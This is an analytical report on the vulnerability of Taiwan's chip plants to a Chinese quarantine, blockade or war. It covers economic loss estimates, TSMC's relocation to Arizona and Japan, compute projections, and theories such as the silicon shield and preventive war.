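In a quarantine, Chinese ships would inspect or turn back some vessels heading for Taiwan, whereas a blockade would stop nearly all sea and air traffic. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a scenario in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. The chip plants could probably keep working during such a quarantine, because they hold stocks of most materials and AI chips are light and valuable enough to export by air.

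Electricity would be Taiwan's weak point in a full blockade. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy. Gas generates nearly half of its electricity and coal about a third, and its last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. Importers have been required to keep only 11 days' supply of gas, because liquefied gas needs expensive refrigerated tanks. *Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS study based on 26 war games, concluded that without new deliveries Taiwan would run out of gas in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks.

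TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could keep the plants running on coal and renewables for some weeks after the gas ran out by accepting blackouts elsewhere. The supply would have to be steady, however. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took about six weeks to return to normal, even though suppliers could still reach it.

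Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in 2026 that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Recent experience partly supports the ministry. Emberland's *Taiwan semiconductor supply chain* (2026) describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran hit Asian energy supplies. Taiwan had been buying about a third of its gas from Qatar, which ships it through the strait, yet TSMC's revenue still rose 12 per cent in the second quarter, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But Taiwan could look for other sellers when Qatari gas stopped, which would not help in a blockade because no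 seller's ships would get through.

Plants also need chemicals, gases, blank wafers and spare parts, many of them from Japan. Some of these keep for only a few months. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects the world's chip stocks to run out within weeks of a full blockade, and thinks idle plants could need months to restart exports. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, and a wafer spends three months or more in the plant. If the half-made wafers spoiled, customers would wait at least that long for new chips after the power came back.

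### Damage in war and deliberate disabling

Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centres, so even accurate missiles could damage chip plants. Bloomberg Economics adds that cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could shut off the plants' utilities, and that engineers might be reluctant to work during a siege. The plants can survive some shocks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its tools working again within ten hours. But it had power, staff and suppliers' help, and its plants were not under attack.

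Replacing wrecked machines would take years. ASML sells about 50 EUV machines a year, and TSMC probably has about half of the 300 or so that ASML has sold. Replacing 150 machines would take all of ASML's output for three years. Once the machines are installed, a plant can need up to another year to start producing in quantity.

Taiwan or its partners might also disable the plants to keep them from an invader. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could shut down the EUV machines remotely. ASML could presumably reverse a remote lock if Taiwan held out, so the world might lose only weeks or months of production. Explosives would do the same lasting damage as a missile. Officials who wrongly expected an invasion could also trigger a remote lock and stop the world's main supply of AI chips.

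### What a captor would get

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the plants inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML's engineers replace worn parts in the EUV machines and diagnose faults, and American companies do the same for many of the other tools. Even if an invader kept the existing lines running, it would struggle to develop the next process, which takes TSMC five to seven years with every supplier's help.

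Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, shows how quickly a plant can fail without foreign support. The United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua stopped production within months. But Jinhua was new and inexperienced. TSMC's staff know their production lines far better, and those who stayed could probably run some lines for months on stocks of parts. They could then strip some machines to repair others.

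If China captured TSMC's plants and could make even a tenth of the processors they now make for Nvidia, those chips would provide more than twice as much compute as Huawei's entire output. But Huawei's main shortage is memory, and South Korea would presumably stop supplying memory to the captured plants. Micron's memory plants in Taiwan could help, if China could keep those running too.

Other gains would be more certain. Chinese engineers could probably keep the older production lines going, since China makes many of the tools and materials for them. They could also study TSMC's records and take apart dozens of modern EUV machines, which would help a Chinese EUV project that has so far relied on parts from old ones. China would also deny American companies the use of the plants, which it may be preparing to do without itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing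 the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to ban companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC.

The argument that captured plants would stop working assumes that foreign governments would cut them off. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the island's chip industry, even peacefully. But American companies would then lose access to Taiwan's chips too. If the United States let companies keep servicing the plants, Beijing could decide who received the chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that Washington would generally have no good response to either peaceful or contested unification, because there were not enough plants elsewhere.

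### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed estimates. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* carried the first set in January 2024, and an update followed in February 2026. The figures show the change in economic output in the first year:

| | War (2024 estimate) | War (2026 estimate) | Blockade (2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −10.2% | −9.6% | −5.3% |
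| Taiwan | −40% | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −16.7% | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.7% | −6.6% | −3.2% |

The 2026 estimate of the loss from a war is $10.6 trillion, a bigger shock than the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its output and Japan 14.7 per cent. This assumes a war that involves the United States but stays within the region and never becomes nuclear.

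The economists first estimated that, without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 per cent of its most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. (CNAS's figure of roughly 90 per cent uses a narrower definition of "most advanced".) They assumed that factories' output would fall in line with their supply of chips, because a car or phone that lacks one essential chip cannot be sold. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics would therefore fall by 60 per cent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips, so production outside China would fall by 75 and 65 per cent respectively.

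They then traced the effects on other industries, such as steelmakers that supply car plants, and added the damage from lost trade and falling financial markets. For the war, they assumed that trade between the United States and China would stop and that America's allies and China would put 50 per cent tariffs on each other's goods. Where an industry faced both a chip shortage and lost exports, they counted only the larger loss. Taiwan's 40 per cent is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model.

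Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 per cent of the world's output. If their production fell by 30 to 60 per cent, the direct loss would be 1.6 to 3.2 per cent of world output. Much of the estimated loss from a blockade therefore comes from indirect effects on other industries, trade and finance.

China's estimated loss in a war fell by about a third between the two studies. The later one assumes that China would keep its older chips for its own factories, which probably explains much of the change. In the 2024 version, described in The Columbian, a war cuts production of advanced electronics by 85 per cent because South Korean chips also become scarce.

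The true cost could be lower, since manufacturers find substitutes. During the shortage of 2021, some carmakers sold cars without features such as heated seats. Bloomberg Economics also assumes for simplicity that the blockade and the war would each last a year, although it expects either to end sooner. But the estimates leave out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may understate how far share prices would fall if investors lost faith in AI. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cut world output by more than 15 per cent.

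Other researchers have measured different things. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a US International Trade Commission working paper in which a major disruption raises American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent. The paper's approach assumes that buyers who can pay still get chips, so it suits a partial disruption better than a blockade. An earlier Rhodium Group study found that a blockade would put $565 billion of Taiwan's trade at high risk, before counting most of the damage from missing chips. A Hudson Institute report of September 2026 put the loss to the United States alone at $1.6 trillion, or about 5 per cent of output. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki describes a confidential study from 2022 that put the US loss at 11 per cent of output, with a larger loss for China.

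### Whether China or the United States has more to lose

In a study published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to follow chips from the plant to machine-tool makers and then to the factories that buy machine tools. The method includes industries that never buy chips themselves but cannot work without products that contain them. It usually treats suppliers as hard to replace, so it suits a sudden shock better than a slow change.

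Bloomberg Economics' figures for a blockade give almost the same ratio, with China's loss of 8.9 per cent being 2.8 times America's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both studies trace chips through input-output tables. But the result is plausible, because manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, and China assembles much of the world's electronics. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the ratio falls to 1.7 because the United States also suffers from the collapse of trade and markets.

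For AI, the United States has more to lose than China. Export controls have already cut China off from most of TSMC's best chips, while American developers rely on them. American developers also rely on Taiwan for the rest of their AI hardware, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 Taiwanese suppliers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines, a category that includes servers, made up a third of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports between January and August 2026.

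### How much production has moved

TSMC has long run plants in China for older kinds of chips. It has recently been expanding in the United States, Japan and Germany, but only the Arizona plants and the second Japanese plant are for advanced processors.

| Site | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4-nanometre processors | Producing since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometre processors | Production due in late 2027 |
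| Arizona, third plant | 2-nanometre and finer processors | Under construction |
| Arizona, packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Applying for a permit in January 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first plant | Older processes, including image sensors | Producing since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second plant | 3-nanometre processors | Production due in 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Older processes for cars and industry | Under construction |

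The dates come from TSMC's statements to investors, as reported by Focus Taiwan and in TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Strong demand has sped up the work. TSMC brought the second Arizona plant forward from 2028, and in July 2026 it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more plants, including packaging, but said the schedule would depend on the market.

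Arizona probably makes well under a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge wafers today. In 2025, under a smaller $165 billion plan, the company expected Arizona to eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips. Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by 2029. That looks out of reach, since TSMC is also building 13 advanced plants in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that shortages of labour and water could also slow the American plants.

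Packaging is a more immediate weakness. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona but has been sending them to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. Until packaging plants open in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan could therefore also cut off the supply of American-made AI chips. Intel and a few companies in South Korea could package some of them, after months of redesign and testing.

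The US–Taiwan trade agreement of 15 January 2026 is meant to speed up the move of chip production to the United States. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm. Taiwan is to provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help bring over their suppliers. In return, the United States capped its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20 per cent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chipmakers that invest there also get better tariff terms. Beijing called the deal "an economic plunder" of Taiwan, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. When American officials spoke of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain, Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said this was impossible.

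More American plants would not make the United States self-sufficient in chips. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency unrealistic because chip plants need materials from so many countries, and recommends approving second suppliers in advance and stockpiling minerals. Money is a smaller obstacle than time to building plants outside Taiwan. TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from about 67 per cent.

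### A one-year halt in AI chips

If the world's stock of compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a halt leaves it with:

share of the expected stock = 2.5^(−length of the halt in years)

A three-month halt would leave the world with about 80 per cent of the compute it expected, a one-year halt with 40 per cent and a two-year halt with 16 per cent. Working compute would keep growing for the first few months, as companies installed chips they had already bought.

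Suppose that chip production for everyone outside China stopped at the end of 2026. On the growth path used earlier, the United States would then have 36 million H100-equivalents and China 5 million. China could still add chips from its own plants. Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, and the last column allows for more than twice that. All figures in the table are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2027.

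| | No halt | Halt, China adds 0.9 | Halt, China adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| China | 12.5 | 5.9 | 7 |
| Gap | 77.5 | 30.1 | 29 |
| American total ÷ Chinese total | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

China would close only 3 to 6 per cent of the 31-million gap in the year. If it made 0.9 million in the first year and doubled production every year, it would need about five years to close the gap, even if the American stock never grew. The halt would help China mainly by keeping the gap from growing to 77.5 million.

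Even this small gain is doubtful. About 40 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, which would be hard to replace in a war. If Chinese companies lost access to the chips they rent abroad, they would probably lose more compute than Huawei makes in a year. The United States had expected to add 54 million H100-equivalents, and if plants outside Taiwan delivered just 2 per cent of that, the American lead would not shrink.

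Chips wearing out could narrow the gap between American and Chinese computing power more than new Chinese chips would. If 5 per cent of each country's chips failed during the year, the United States would lose 1.8 million H100-equivalents and China 0.25 million, a difference larger than Huawei's entire output.

AI would keep improving during a halt as developers found better methods. But at the pace Ho and colleagues measured for such improvements, effective compute would grow less than threefold in a year instead of about sevenfold.

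## Whether chips make a war over Taiwan more or less likely

A war over Taiwan would probably stop the chip plants, at great cost to both China and the United States. Some analysts conclude that the plants protect Taiwan, some that they make it a target, and others that they matter little to Beijing. To compare these views, suppose that China's leaders would attack only if:

chance of success × value of controlling Taiwan − cost of the war > value of waiting

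Leaders do not really calculate like this, and nobody can put a number on national pride. But the formula helps to show where the arguments differ:

| Argument | What chips are supposed to change | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon shield | War costs more, and the United States is likelier to intervene | Lower |
| Prize | Taiwan is worth more to China | Higher |
| "Broken Nest" | A threat to destroy the plants makes Taiwan worth less and war cost more | Lower |
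| Trade expectations | Export controls make waiting less attractive | Higher |
| Relocation | Plants in Arizona make the United States less likely to intervene | Higher |
| Political motives | Very little, because sovereignty matters far more | About the same |

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison proposed in 2000 that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan, because too many countries needed its technology exports to let China cut off the supply. An essay in the online magazine Domino Theory points out that China was then negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and could not have taken Taiwan by force.

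Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to act as a "silicon shield", deterring a Chinese attack through its effect on both Beijing and Washington. In theory, Beijing would hold back because a war would stop the plants, the loss of chips would damage China's economy, and the Communist Party relies on growth for much of its support. Washington would defend Taiwan because American companies need the chips, and Beijing would be more cautious because it expects this.

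China has avoided disrupting the chip trade in smaller disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles near the island but mostly limited its trade sanctions to farm products. The political scientist Dale Copeland notes that it did not sanction Taiwanese chips.

The prospect of economic damage may not stop China when sovereignty is at stake. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Europe was its main customer for gas. Pham and Scholten argue in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that the type of trade matters more than the amount. Russia could sell its oil elsewhere, but China has no other source of the machines and materials that an advanced chip plant needs. In their view, TSMC protects Taiwan only because it depends on ASML, Zeiss, Japanese chemical makers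 and American software companies, and China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make chips with Taiwanese supplies alone. They expect the effect to be strongest against a full invasion and weaker against a blockade or lesser pressure.

The American part of the shield has a different weakness. Fighting for the plants could destroy them. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would reduce US output by about twice as much as a blockade would. A president who cared only about next year's economy would therefore have a reason to bargain with Beijing once a blockade began. The case for fighting would have to rest on a longer-term goal, such as keeping Beijing from deciding who gets the world's best chips.

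Events in 2026 also suggest that needing Taiwan's chips does not commit Washington to much. The United States relied heavily on TSMC that year, but Trump held back the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan after his visit to Beijing in May. In September, according to an envoy quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026), Trump played down the sale when speaking to Xi, calling it one of many, and asked whether China wanted to buy American weapons too. A senior Taiwanese diplomat was still making the case for the shield that week, saying in AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that arming Taiwan serves American interests partly because Taiwan supplies the world with semiconductors.

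### The plants as a prize

Taiwan would be worth more to China if China could take over the plants and run them. A commentator quoted by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, suggests that controlling advanced chipmaking may be like controlling the oil supply in the twentieth century. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a think tank under China's main planning agency, said that China should seize TSMC if the West sanctioned China as it had Russia. Her remark is the best-known Chinese statement of the idea, but it was not government policy.

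A conqueror would find a chip plant harder to keep running than an oil field. When Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies in 1942, the defenders blew up many wells and refineries, but Japanese engineers restored output to roughly three-quarters of its pre-war level by the following year. The oil was still in the ground, whereas a TSMC plant needs parts, chemicals and servicing from foreign companies every week. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg", as Taiwan News reported.

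The older production lines and the company's technical records would still be useful to China. But China already makes older chips in large numbers, so these gains look small compared with the losses from a war.

China could also threaten the plants to gain leverage. In the autumn of 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese embassy posted a message to "separatist forces" saying that a Chinese satellite system covered Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight plants. Domino Theory also takes the message as a hint that China could cut off the chips if export controls continued. China could do that without running the plants.

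### Making the plants worthless to an invader

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) propose using Taiwan's chip plants to deter an invasion. They believe that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. An American threat to fight might therefore fail to convince Beijing, and carrying it out could lead to nuclear war.

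"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" (2021) proposes that Taiwan and the United States make a Chinese victory not worth having. Taiwan would plan to destroy TSMC's plants during an invasion, and its partners would offer refuge to the engineers. Taiwan could also aim missiles at SMIC's plant in Shanghai, while the United States and its allies prepared to stop all chip exports to China. Washington might also signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons after an attack. To make waiting easier for China to accept, the United States would restate that it has no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state.

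Taiwan would struggle to convince Beijing that it would destroy its own chip plants. Once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan would gain little by wrecking its most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic trigger, but a false alarm could then destroy the plants in peacetime. They also cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. But Sweden kept selling ore to Germany for most of the war, so Germany had a good reason not to invade. China can now buy few of TSMC's best AI chips, so it has less to lose from the plants' destruction than it did in 2021.

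Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants if China invaded. When Bloomberg reported in 2022 that American contingency plans included evacuating the company's engineers and destroying its plants, the Taiwanese official Chen Ming-tong answered that there was no need to destroy them, because production would stop once foreign suppliers cut them off. In May 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton suggested telling China that the United States would "blow up TSMC" if China invaded Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected at once that this would do enormous damage to the world economy. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News).

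Hioe (2023), a Taiwanese-American writer, objects that proposals like Moulton's ignore what Taiwanese people want. Hioe argues that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war against Taiwan, and that talk of one gives material to Chinese disinformation and to the Taiwanese government's domestic opponents. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan's army also needs chips for its missiles, and presents a chip embargo against China as a better option.

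McKinney and Harris expected Taiwanese people to have grave concerns, but argued that losing the plants would hurt them far less than a war between great powers on and around their island. Chen's objection, which is harder to answer, is that if suppliers could stop the plants by withdrawing, explosives would add little to China's losses but would make Taiwan's permanent. A remote lock on the EUV machines would affect China in much the same way, and ASML could reverse it if Taiwan survived.

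### Losing access as a reason to fight

Trade makes a country richer but also leaves it vulnerable if the trade stops. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argues that trade's effect on peace depends on what leaders expect. Leaders who expect trade to continue have good reason to avoid war, but those who expect to lose vital goods foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to fight while they are still strong.

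Japan in 1941 is Copeland's main example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of South-East Asia, where it could get its own oil. Copeland warned in August 2022 that China might make a similar choice about Taiwan if it thought Washington was about to cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips. He urged the Biden administration to reassure Beijing. Less than two months later, the administration introduced its first broad controls on AI chips.

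China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since then. It has found other ways to get chips and has invested in making its own. Its regulators are considering a ban on ordering advanced chips from TSMC, which would be strange if the government might go to war for access to them.

This record weakens Copeland's argument but doesn't refute it, because the cut-off was only partial. Chinese companies can still buy ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machines, and banning those too would do much more harm. Copeland also expected China to be cautious because an attack would bring sanctions and might accidentally destroy the plants. But the comparison with Japan has the same flaw as the prize argument, because captured chip plants probably could not replace lost imports the way captured oil fields could.

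Pham and Scholten also think that export controls make war more likely, because a China that has learned to manage without foreign suppliers has less to lose from a war. This is nearly the opposite of Copeland's fear, which is that China will be dependent and desperate. If Copeland is right, the danger is greatest soon after a cut-off, while China has no good substitute. Pham and Scholten's argument implies that the danger grows as Chinese replacements improve, which for the most advanced chips probably means the 2030s.

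They recommend narrow controls that expire unless Washington renews them, with clear conditions for lifting them. They accept that controls can slow China's development of autonomous weapons and other military AI, which might lower China's chance of winning a war. Their preference for narrow controls therefore depends on judging that the risk of war is spread over many years. An analyst who expected an attack soon could reasonably prefer stricter controls.

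### Whether plants in Arizona weaken the American commitment

Many people in Taiwan worry that each advanced plant TSMC builds in Arizona gives the United States less reason to protect them. Beijing might then expect less resistance. Domino Theory cites polls in which a majority of Taiwanese thought moving production abroad weakens the silicon shield, and more than 80 per cent thought TSMC was investing in the United States because of American pressure.

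The argument assumes that the United States would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, but the United States began protecting the island before the chip industry existed. President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded. Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during the crisis of 1995–96, when TSMC was still a small company.

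Taiwan's leaders now use this history to play down the silicon shield. President Lai told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that American support began before the chip industry became important and rested on the Taiwan Relations Act and other long-standing promises. Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister, told *Foreign Policy* that he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and that Taiwan's location, values and democracy had mattered first. Both have an obvious reason to say this while TSMC is expanding abroad, but the history supports them.

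American dependence on Taiwan will not end soon, because TSMC is expanding on the island as well as in Arizona. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that the rush for AI chips could tie the two economies more closely and strengthen the shield. It also finds that the Trump administration's forceful methods have reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. If people in Taiwan stopped expecting American help, they might be less willing to resist Chinese pressure, even if Washington still meant to help.

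Relocation could also make the United States more willing to fight. A country that gets all its best chips from Taiwan has a lot to lose from any war there, and China could exploit this by threatening the plants. With a second source at home, an American president would have more freedom to send ships through a blockade. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Pham and Scholten think the danger lies in trying to bring the whole supply chain home, but they regard a few plants in Arizona as a sensible precaution that keeps the allies dependent on one another.

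### Beijing's political motives

Under China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, the state should use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if peaceful reunification becomes impossible. None of these conditions mentions technology or trade. China also threatened Taiwan in the 1950s, when the island's main exports were sugar and rice.

The timing of military exercises points the same way. China has held seven major exercises around Taiwan since Pelosi's visit, by Domino Theory's count, and each followed a political event:

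| Exercise | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi visited Taipei |
| April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen met Pelosi's successor in California |
| August 2023 | Lai, then vice-president, stopped in the United States |
| May 2024 | Lai became president |
| October 2024 | Lai gave a National Day speech |
| April 2025 (Strait Thunder 2025A) | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" |
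| December 2025 (Justice Mission 2025) | The United States announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan |

No major exercise began within a month of the American chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 or January 2025. A large naval deployment in December 2024 came a week after new controls, but also just after Lai had visited Hawaii and Guam. The last exercise in the table began three weeks after Trump offered to let China buy Nvidia's H200, though on Copeland's theory better access to chips should have eased the pressure. The timing of China's military activity is fairly good evidence of what it wants to punish or discourage in public, but weaker evidence of what would make it start a war.

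The two exercises of 2025 resembled parts of a blockade. In Strait Thunder, Chinese forces practised boarding ships and striking energy facilities. In Justice Mission, they fired live rockets into the zone just outside Taiwan's territorial waters and practised keeping foreign forces away. Domino Theory describes the series of exercises as steadily escalating. An American official quoted in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) considered the 2025 exercises smaller and less threatening than those of earlier years, and saw a partial return to earlier levels in 2026. Both assessments could be right if the forces shrank while their tasks became more realistic.

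American intelligence agencies also emphasise politics and military readiness. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment that March that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. It expected their decision to depend on the readiness of their forces, on Taiwan's politics and on whether the United States would fight. Its section on Taiwan mentions chips only as something a war would disrupt. The assessment is consistent with the Pentagon's view in late 2025, reported in Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, because China could build that ability without planning to invade that year.

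By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times reports that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Beijing was also waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election, hoping for a friendlier government. The officials expected the risk to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term in a row, especially under Lai. They believed China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion would have to succeed quickly.

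Expert surveys give a similar picture of what China can do. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, only about a quarter of the American specialists and a sixth of the Taiwanese specialists thought China could successfully invade at the time, but most in both groups thought it could impose a quarantine or blockade. A year later, about 65 per cent of the strategists who answered an Atlantic Council survey expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. Neither survey measured how much chips affected the risk.

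Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and Xi's public demands about Taiwan concerned independence and arms sales. At the White House in September, Xi pressed Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, according to Chinese state media. Afterwards, Trump said only that the subject had come up and that Xi understood the American position. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions the meeting left unresolved. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the United States must do "the right thing" over Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks (Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026)). The leaders also disagreed about AI chips and export controls (Ng's *Trump,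 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

All this supports the view that China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political. Chips can still have an effect, because the prospect of economic damage can delay an attack whatever the motive. In 1975 Mao Zedong told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger that China could wait a hundred years for Taiwan. Mao never gave up the claim, but was flexible about when to pursue it. China's leaders probably still have some of that flexibility, and the likely damage to their economy is one reason to wait.

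Chips are only part of that damage, since a war would cut trade and shake financial markets even if Taiwan made none. Military risk probably restrains Beijing more. McKinney and Harris (2024) argue in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* that China once had several reasons not to invade, each sufficient on its own, including its inability to conquer the island quickly. As some of these reasons weaken, the others matter more. The silicon shield may therefore make a difference in a close decision, but it is unlikely to stop leaders who are confident of a quick victory or who believe that Taiwan is about to separate permanently.

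### Evidence that would separate the arguments

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon shield | Chinese pressure grows as China's own chips improve, without a political trigger | China blockades Taiwan while still heavily dependent on its chips |
| Prize | China trains crews and stockpiles parts to run TSMC's machines | Chinese war plans treat the plants as ordinary targets |
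| Trade expectations | Military pressure rises after new chip controls and falls when Washington relaxes them | Pressure keeps following political events |
| Relocation | American leaders cite Arizona as a reason to do less for Taiwan | American support holds steady or grows as the Arizona plants open |
| Political motives | Pressure falls if a friendlier party wins in Taiwan, with the chip industry unchanged | Pressure stays the same whoever governs Taiwan |

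Some of this evidence would be hard to interpret. For example, China already recruits Taiwanese chip engineers, but it would need them for its own plants even if it didn't want TSMC's.

Taiwan's election in January 2028 is the best test, because it could change the island's politics within months while the chip industry changes very little. If the Kuomintang wins and China reduces its military exercises, that would support the political explanation. The result may still be ambiguous, because by then TSMC's second Arizona plant should have just begun production and Chinese companies may be making more of their own memory, and the United States will elect a new president that November.

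## Whether fear of a rival's AI lead could cause an attack

China's leaders might also attack because they feared how strong AI was about to make the United States. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. China could target Taiwan's chip plants or American data centres. The United States could have a similar motive if it had a large lead and expected to lose it.

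### Why leaders may reject a deal that suits both sides

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some bargain that would leave both states better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asked why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other, since each side has reasons to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its resolve. They may also face a commitment problem. No court can force a great power to honour a deal, so a deal can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

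Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a shift in power creates this difficulty. A rising state has to offer its rival enough concessions to prevent an attack now. It can make some of them today, but many may have to come later, when it will be strong enough to withhold them. If the shift is large and fast, the rival does better by attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

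War can break out even when the two sides understand each other perfectly. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims and realized that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### A worked example

Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year, but only q in any later year. The winner keeps the prize for good, and the war costs each side c in every year from then on. The declining state values each year's gains at d times those of the year before. Fighting now is worth:

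value of war = (p − c) ÷ (1 − d)

To keep the peace, the most the rising state can do this year is hand over the whole prize. From next year it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting:

value of peace = 1 + d × (q − c) ÷ (1 − d)

The declining state therefore attacks if:

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c)

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12.

| Chance of winning later (q) | p − dq | Value of war | Value of peace | Choice |
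|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.095 | 3.0 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 2.8 | War |

A fall of about eight percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. Each state would get 5 from sharing the prize equally forever and only 3 from fighting, but the rising state cannot make a binding promise to keep sharing.

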